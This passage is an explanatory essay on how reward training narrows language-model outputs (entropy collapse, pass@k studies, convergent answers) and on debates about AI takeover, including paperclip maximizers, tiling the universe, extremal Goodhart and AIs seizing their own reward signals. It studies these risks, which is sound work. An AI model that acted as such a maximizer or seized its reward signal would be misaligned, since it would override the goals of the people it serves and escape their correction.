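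Better rewards wouldn't prevent this collapse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text was the best, people still wouldn't want a model that produced only that text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective and suggests dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it. The model should then give answers in proportion to their rewards, so two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would appear about 53% and 47% of the time. Designers can therefore avoid the collapse, but only by training for something other than the highest expected reward.

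### Fewer options, better scores

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It equals −Σ p · ln p, which is 0.69 for two equally likely answers, 0.58 for a 73 to 27 split, and 0.0005 for the split when b is 0.01. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy while models learned to reason. Unless the researchers intervened, it fell sharply early in training, and performance R followed the entropy H according to

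R = c − a · e^H,

where a and c are constants fitted to the data. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, since it is 2 for an even choice between two. Performance therefore rose in a straight line as the number of options fell, and would reach its limit, c − a, when only one option was left.

According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, the experiments covered eleven models from four families, with three training algorithms and no penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that most of the loss comes from reinforcing the pieces of text that did better than expected, and that the variety of the training data affects how far entropy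 falls.

But a model can do better if it loses its variety more slowly. Cui and colleagues limited the updates that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method, reports that this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard competition, rose from 21.8 to 36.8. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only two points on average.

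Performance also tracks entropy less consistently than the formula suggests. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that the ones that kept more entropy didn't reliably perform better. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71 per cent of problems on a standard test. With another method, which Cui and colleagues had designed to preserve entropy, the score on the same test fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Entropy measures every kind of variation, including differences in wording and plain mistakes, so losing some of it may do no harm.

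### Whether training loses solutions

A more direct test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k attempts is correct. Suppose one model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model scores higher, by 50 per cent to 5. With 256 attempts, the first solves nearly every problem, while the second still solves half.

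*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this contrast in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained for reward did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised success with one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily declined.

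Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models' successes could be lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right. Making the trained model's choices more random, until its entropy matched the original's, recovered only part of the loss. Adding a penalty with a strength of 0.001 didn't help either, which is unsurprising because, under the formula, a penalty that weak hardly restrains a model.

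Several papers from 2026 explain the loss or dispute what it means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't add to the problems the model can solve. Continued practice still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

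Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. They take this as evidence that reward training can add abilities, and that the overall decline hides the gains. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the original model may have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time.

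*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the original model could solve only occasionally. If a correct method turns up once in a hundred attempts, eight attempts will miss it 92 per cent of the time. Training may then settle on a wrong method before the right one appears, much as Rothschild's seller abandons the better price.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their models a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just beyond the limit of each model's ability, then trained the models for reward. They repeated this process for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original models' level, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. Since the teacher supplied the new methods, this fits Yue and colleagues' view that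 ordinary training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. It also shows that training for reward needn't narrow a model if another source keeps supplying variety.

### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor, that have no single correct answer. They chose the requests from about 26,000 that people had made to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company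 wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues found two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. They also collected 31,250 human judgements and found that the models used to score answers matched people least well where people disagreed. This suggests one way training could narrow creative work, since a single quality score may penalise an answer that some people love and others dislike.

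Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these results show much less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request would be far more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

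The two clusters held up less well in a new set of 750 metaphors from 15 models, where 80.5 per cent used a river, 13.6 per cent used a weaver, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Repetition was still heavy, but it fell when the request told the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. One measure of variety more than tripled. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, so much of the new variety may have been in the wording.

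Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. Humans have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model may repeat the metaphor because it is common in the training text. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. The studies also didn't compare models before and after reward training, so they are weaker evidence about optimization than the work on mathematics, even though their results look more like a monoculture.

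### What two copies of a model talk about

Anthropic found a different kind of repetition when it let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk freely. According to its May 2025 system card, a report on the model's behaviour in tests, 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations soon turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. Most then moved on to spiritual themes by the thirtieth turn, often with profuse thanks, strings of emoji and near-silence. *Primers • Claude 4*, a secondary summary, overstates the result by applying the 90 to 100 per cent figure to this final state.

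Anthropic called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. According to passages quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, it "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors" and appeared in other Claude models too. When the copies could end a conversation themselves, they usually did so after the philosophy and the thanks, before the blissful stage. Some of the repetition therefore came from making them continue when they had nothing left to discuss.

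The most common topic has since changed. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). The later Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its own words were a performance (about 46 per cent), and about half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were about the conversation itself. The Opus 4 figure is consistent with the one from 2025, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without it being the main topic.

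These results show that each model has its own habits, but they don't show that optimization caused them. Each message becomes the input for the next, so a slight tendency to agree or give thanks can grow with every turn. The interviewer in *Claude Finds God*, a discussion with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, also describes "some sort of feedback loop". To test whether reward training matters, researchers would need to run the same conversations with versions of the models from before that training.

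### Searches that keep a varied archive

Some of the most successful search methods deliberately avoid narrowing too soon. Quality-diversity algorithms look for a good solution of every kind instead of a single best one. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, a designer chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into cells. The algorithm picks a design from its archive, changes it slightly, and measures the new design's features and performance. The new design goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or contains a worse design. Tall robots therefore don't compete with short ones, and a mediocre design can survive if the algorithm has found nothing better for its cell.

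Selecting for novelty can improve the best design found, because the route to it may pass through designs that score badly. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends, some of them close to the exit. When they selected the robots that got closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs produced one that escaped. When they ignored the exit and selected robots that ended up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. They designed the maze to be misleading, which favours novelty, but difficult engineering problems can have similar dead ends.

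Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses an archive based partly on MAP-Elites. Language models propose changes to computer programs, automatic tests score the results, and the archive keeps a range of good programs for the models to build on. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

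When the developers made AlphaEvolve start from the same initial program every time, it did much worse on the problems they tested. This shows that building on earlier results helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from keeping those results varied. The maze is better evidence on that point, though it is much further from practical work.

### New mathematics from trained models

Systems that companies train for reward also made discoveries in 2026, including one about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had long relied on a 1999 hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables, for some fixed positive number c. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic,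 2026) refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, generating 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month.

These models could still find an algorithm that no human had found in over 25 years, whatever variety they had lost in training. This is strong evidence against the idea that reward training limits a model to familiar results. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' narrower finding, since nobody has reported whether the same models could have found the algorithm before reward training, given enough attempts. But working through 14 million tokens is also very different from giving one answer to a competition problem. A model with only a few likely next steps at each point may still explore many possibilities over a long piece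 of work.

Anthropic described such a search in more detail in August 2026, after a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the staff member asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The staff member's later messages mostly encouraged Claude to continue, so a person, rather than the model, decided to continue the search.

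### When varied search leads to narrow use

AlphaEvolve and the 3-SAT search both fit the pattern of the cheesecake eater, which tries many options and then uses the best. Once someone has the faster way to multiply matrices, they have no reason to use the slower ones for variety. The loss of entropy in training can also fit this pattern, if a model has tried enough methods before it settles on one.

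Repetitive AI systems often haven't searched enough to justify settling on one pattern. A model that makes eight attempts at a problem and then reinforces whatever worked commits far earlier than a good player of a multi-armed bandit would. Its narrowness comes from a short search, and a more capable optimizer would try to correct it. The river metaphor for time is an even weaker example of settling after a search. No search established that it was the best metaphor, and many readers have seen it so often that they would prefer a fresh one. The blissful conversations had no score to maximize during them, so they didn't exploit the result of any search.

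A varied search doesn't always lead to narrow use. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot an archive of about 13,000 ways to walk. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tested a few alternatives and was walking again within two minutes. A robot with only its fastest gait would have had to learn to walk again from scratch. Something similar may hold for language models. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models whose training preserved entropy could still learn when they moved on to another task.

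## From a possible agent to a likely one

Showing that a mind could end up repeating itself is much easier than showing that most minds, or the ones people will actually build, would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk often move from the first kind of claim to the second. They defend the modest thesis that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, but elsewhere rely on the bolder thesis that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship.

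In *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky explicitly claims that the vast majority of possible maximizers would mostly repeat their best option.

### A majority of what?

There are infinitely many possible goals, so "the vast majority" of them has no clear meaning without a way to weight them. Similarly, the proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are listed. It is half in the usual order but a third in a list with two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), though both lists include every number.

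Suppose an agent will press one of two buttons 100 times, and its goal gives each button a fixed reward. If we pick the two rewards at random, one will almost certainly be higher, and the agent will press that button every time. Almost every goal of this kind therefore leads to repetition.

Now suppose the goal assigns a random score to each complete sequence of 100 presses, so that every sequence is equally likely to score highest. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰, and at most 2,046 of them consist of a block of ten or fewer presses repeated to the end. The chance that the agent's highest-scoring sequence is one of these is less than 2 in 10²⁷.

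Both kinds of agent maximize expected utility. Most agents of the second kind would want a sequence that looks like coin tosses and would have no interest in discovering anything, so they would do little to reassure someone who values novelty. But they don't repeat their best option, and if every possible scoring of sequences counts equally, they outnumber the agents that do.

One of Yudkowsky's readers complained about this when the essay appeared, and suggested that the claim might be true if simpler goals were given more weight. A common rule halves a goal's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe then gets 2⁸⁰ times the weight of one that takes 100 bits, such as an arbitrary list of 100 button presses. "Always press the left button" gets a high weight under this rule, but so does "follow the binary digits of pi", which never settles into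 a repeating block. It also isn't clear why simplicity should decide which minds come to exist, since nobody chooses the billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network by looking for the shortest description of a goal.

### Weighting minds by how they arise

Another reader proposed weighting minds by their chances of arising and surviving. If two mutations are equally probable but one drives the other extinct, the survivor should count for far more. This reader also suspected that an animal that keeps exploring evolves more easily than one that explores for a while and then stops.

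A commenter on the LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* asks how likely a set of values is, given an environment and a way of developing. This is much closer to what people worried about the future want to know. The commenter's example is a world that consists only of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. The commenter suggests that cooperation would be a convergent value there. But always cheating is also stable, since neither player gains by changing alone, so even a complete description of the environment may not settle which values emerge.

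Yudkowsky's own estimates depend on a mind's origin. He gave them in the discussion under *Value is Fragile*, in words rather than numbers.

| Trait | Chance in an evolved alien species | Chance in a paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Human-like boredom | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

The paperclip maximizer Yudkowsky had in mind either grew out of self-improving code or was built by careless programmers. He gave aliens a medium chance of having boredom, because nervous systems commonly get used to things and people have turned this into a moral value. *In Praise of Boredom*, his early essay, also says that evolved aliens might or might not acquire it. This is a considerable concession to anyone who thinks the taste for novelty is common among evolved minds. He gave machines a low chance of having boredom but offered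 little argument for it, as a reader pointed out, and he wasn't considering machines trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

*Varieties of Doom*, a more recent LessWrong essay, is far more optimistic about AI successors to humanity. It estimates the chance that they would share each of six traits with people, including consciousness, boredom, active learning and a refusal to seize their own reward signals. Multiplying these estimates gives a 46 per cent chance that they would have all six, which the essay lowers to about a third to allow for traits it left out. The chance that they would have none, which it treats as the classic paperclip scenario, is 4 in 10 million. Part of its case is that different large models seem to learn similar internal representations of the world, which makes the space of possible minds look smaller.

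The essay's multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent. Six independent traits with an 88 per cent chance each would also give about a 46 per cent chance of having them all, and about a 1 in 330,000 chance of having none. If the traits always came together, those chances would be 88 per cent and 12 per cent. The essay's figures also imply a 54 per cent chance that at least one trait is missing, and Yudkowsky's thesis is that losing one can be enough. Two systems can also represent the world in the same way and want different things from it.

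### Goals with many parts

The agents in the usual examples of tiling have very simple goals, so one might expect a mind with many interests to make a more interesting universe. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind with 200 odd wants, including a not very human taste for symmetry and a liking for code that uses memory elegantly. It adds these wants up into one score.

Suppose each want adds to the score without limit, and all of them compete for the same resources. A unit of resources can become a crystal worth 5 points for symmetry, a program worth 4.9 points for elegant code, or a symmetrical computer worth 3 points for each of the two wants. The computer scores 6 in total, so the agent makes only this compound pattern, which serves both wants. If the computer were worth only 2 points for each want, the agent would fill the universe with crystals, and its liking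 for elegant code would have no effect on what it made. The same could happen to 199 of the 200 wants.

If each want is gradually satisfied, the result is a mixture. With 200 equally strong wants that all follow the same square-root curve, each gets half a per cent of the resources, or five million galaxies out of a billion.

Wants may also differ in how quickly they are satisfied. Suppose 199 of them each produce a value of √x from x galaxies, while the last produces x^0.9. An agent with one galaxy would give the last want only about a billionth of it. With about 340 galaxies, it would give the last want half. With a billion, it would give the other 199 wants fewer than 4,000 galaxies in total and the last want the rest. The agent would seem to have broad interests while small, and would become more monotonous as it expanded.

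Complexity alone therefore doesn't protect variety. The outcome depends on whether any want keeps growing after the others are nearly satisfied, and whether satisfying that want requires copies of one thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex" and only loosely related to what developers trained them for. They also allow that an AI's goals might conflict, change over time, or concern its own internal state. The paperclip maximizer and the cheesecake eater are therefore poor forecasts of what anyone will build, even in the view of two people who use them as examples. The reasoning about additive scores still applies to complicated goals, but these simple cases are not evidence that real preferences will be additive.

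One of the complicated preferences might be a kind of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI rewarded early on for exploring could develop instincts about information, though these probably wouldn't match human curiosity. If such an instinct were one of 200 preferences in an additive score, the AI might devote no resources to satisfying it.

### How near a miss can be

The replayed moment suggests that developers could get almost every human value right and still lose everything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts this. She compares leaving out boredom with leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that has learned from a great many photographs hardly ever makes that mistake. She shows eight computer-generated faces, which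 she did not select, to make the point. (She did once see one made of neon green goo.)

Grace also points out that people's values differ, so "human values" cover a region rather than a single point. An AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other person deciding the future. She says she can't describe a utility function close enough to ours to come out of extensive training but still disastrous.

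Yudkowsky's later version of the replayed moment, in which aliens are much less prone to boredom than people, partly addresses Grace's question by showing that a value can be present but too weak. But "much less" is still a large error, and Grace is asking about small ones.

Whether an error is small also depends on how one measures it, just as "majority" depends on how one weights minds. Boredom may be only one line on a written list of values, but it affects nearly everything people do, from changing the subject to changing careers. A system that learned from a record of human behavior without picking up boredom would keep making bad predictions, so the replaying mind may be much further from us than it looks. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce that particular mind. However, a system can predict boredom accurately in others without getting bored itself.

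In reply to the comparison with faces, Soares said he would be impressed when an image made as face-like as possible still looked human. Face generators normally produce typical faces, but searching for the image that a face detector rates highest can produce something grotesque. A critic answered that nobody has to use these systems that way. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a powerful AI would aim for a typical good future or search for the highest-scoring one, as a tiling agent does.

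The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why the search could matter so much in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. Two scores may match closely for ordinary futures but bear little relation to each other at the extremes, a problem known as extremal Goodhart. An AI that optimizes hard enough goes far beyond ordinary cases, so the future that is best by a slightly wrong score might be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the two scores diverge.

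A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose an AI chooses among a million futures by giving each a score equal to its true value plus an error. The true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- **Bell-curve errors:** If the errors follow the same curve, the chosen future has an expected true value of about 3.4, compared with 4.9 for the best one available. The AI gets about 71 per cent of the possible gain, and this share stays the same however many futures it searches.
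- **Power-law errors:** Suppose the smallest error is 1, and errors ten times as large are a thousand times as rare. The largest of a million errors is then typically around 100, which swamps any difference in true value. The chosen future has an expected true value of about 0.04, hardly better than one picked at random.

Grace's optimism seems right if the errors are like the first kind, and Yudkowsky's pessimism seems right if they are like the second. Nobody knows which kind a trained system's errors would resemble over futures unlike any in its training.

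Carlsmith also notices that the argument has no obvious stopping point. Some of his friends would happily accept a future of repeated bliss. Utilitarians who disagree slightly about which pleasure is best might find each other's hedonium nearly worthless. If every small difference in values is fatal under extreme optimization, then most people are paperclip maximizers to one another. Carlsmith finds this conclusion unappealing and thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips. If he is right, an AI with nearly human values might do much better too.

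### Minds without a single score

All of this assumes that the AI is trying to maximize something, but Grace thinks many useful systems won't be. She calls them weak pseudo-agents, which reliably push towards some result in familiar conditions but don't look for every possible way to get more of it. One example might be a huge collection of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. Nothing in those rules would lead the system to tidy the galaxy. Even an AI that made clever plans for a supermarket chain might just behave like a person running one.

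Grace adds that if maximizers tend to cause trouble for their owners, customers will have a reason to buy something else. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines an argument that advanced AI would act like a maximizer anyway. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, it will swap the apple for a pear, the pear for a banana, and the banana for an apple, ending up where it started but three pennies poorer. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't lose money like this, so one might expect a capable AI to become a maximizer. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think that training an AI to use scarce resources efficiently tends to make its preferences fit a single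 score.

But an agent only loses its pennies if somebody offers it the trades, and it could protect itself by refusing to buy back what it has sold. The argument also isn't a reason to expect repetition, because an agent that consistently wanted variety would be just as safe from exploitation as one that consistently wanted paperclips.

Whether AIs become maximizers may depend on how they develop. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests an AI that rapidly rewrites itself would probably become one, because it would keep removing its own inconsistencies. If many AIs in an economy instead build newer ones gradually, buyers' demand for trust and reliability might matter more.

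*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that one is a plausible result of training, self-modification and competition. It predicts that capable systems will develop abstract motivations that depend on context. It argues that a paperclip maximizer would have to translate the concept of a paperclip into new terms whenever its understanding of physics changed, and that this effort would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that valued intelligence itself.

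The size of the disadvantage matters, and so does how long it lasts. A rival that grows 1 per cent more in each period will be only 2.7 times as large after 100 periods, but about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. A paperclip maximizer could also put off making paperclips and compete as hard as anyone until it had won. The essay admits that an early winner might lock in a foolish goal, and calls this the real crux. The essay's alternative, an agent that wants as much intelligence as possible, might also lead to tiling. If one design gives the most computing power per kilogram, the agent might copy that design everywhere, though the copies could be thinking about different things.

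### Predictions that nobody can test yet

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about the systems that exist before superintelligence. According to the paper, they count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence of alien drives and attribute its good behaviour to training that taught it to seem friendly. The paper compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with many motives, including sinister ones, but that is no reason to believe in the sinister ones.

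They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all of a network's connections directly. They think this is more like a person's upbringing, and someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. If they are right, an AI trained on human behaviour might well acquire something like human boredom.

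Readers replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that sound reasoning is some evidence of them before then. That is fair, since nobody can watch an agent with a billion galaxies. But the reasoning depends on its premises, and some of the premises about tiling can be tested sooner. Researchers could check whether a system's wants level off as it gets more resources, although the agent with 200 wants shows how misleading a small test could be.

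*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results that would count against its thesis. They include capable models that keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly, and agents with narrow goals that, in complex environments, routinely beat agents seeking general intelligence.

### Several tilers

The discussion so far has assumed that a single agent controls everything within reach. Suppose instead that a thousand tilers with different goals divide a billion galaxies equally. Each fills a region of a million galaxies, roughly a hundred galaxies across, with its own pattern, so a traveller would see the same pattern until they crossed a border. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that a scattering of paperclip maximizers with slightly different ideas of a paperclip might be quite interesting.

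Trade could make the patchwork more uniform. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer each own half the galaxies, and someone invents an object that each of them values at 60 per cent of its favourite. Both would be better off if they agreed to fill all the galaxies with the new object, because each would then get 60 per cent of its maximum possible value instead of 50 per cent.

Competition is a more promising source of variety, because an agent that stops learning may lose to one that keeps learning. A critic of Yudkowsky therefore suggested that people try to preserve competition instead of writing down a final list of values. But competition doesn't always reward intelligence. Ants thrive with little intelligence, and in Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory, small, fast programs that copy themselves can beat more sophisticated ones.

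Competition may also end through conquest, through a treaty, or because the rivals can no longer reach each other. Within a few hundred billion years, the expansion of the universe will carry separate groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A tiler alone in its group would then have no outside rivals to learn about.
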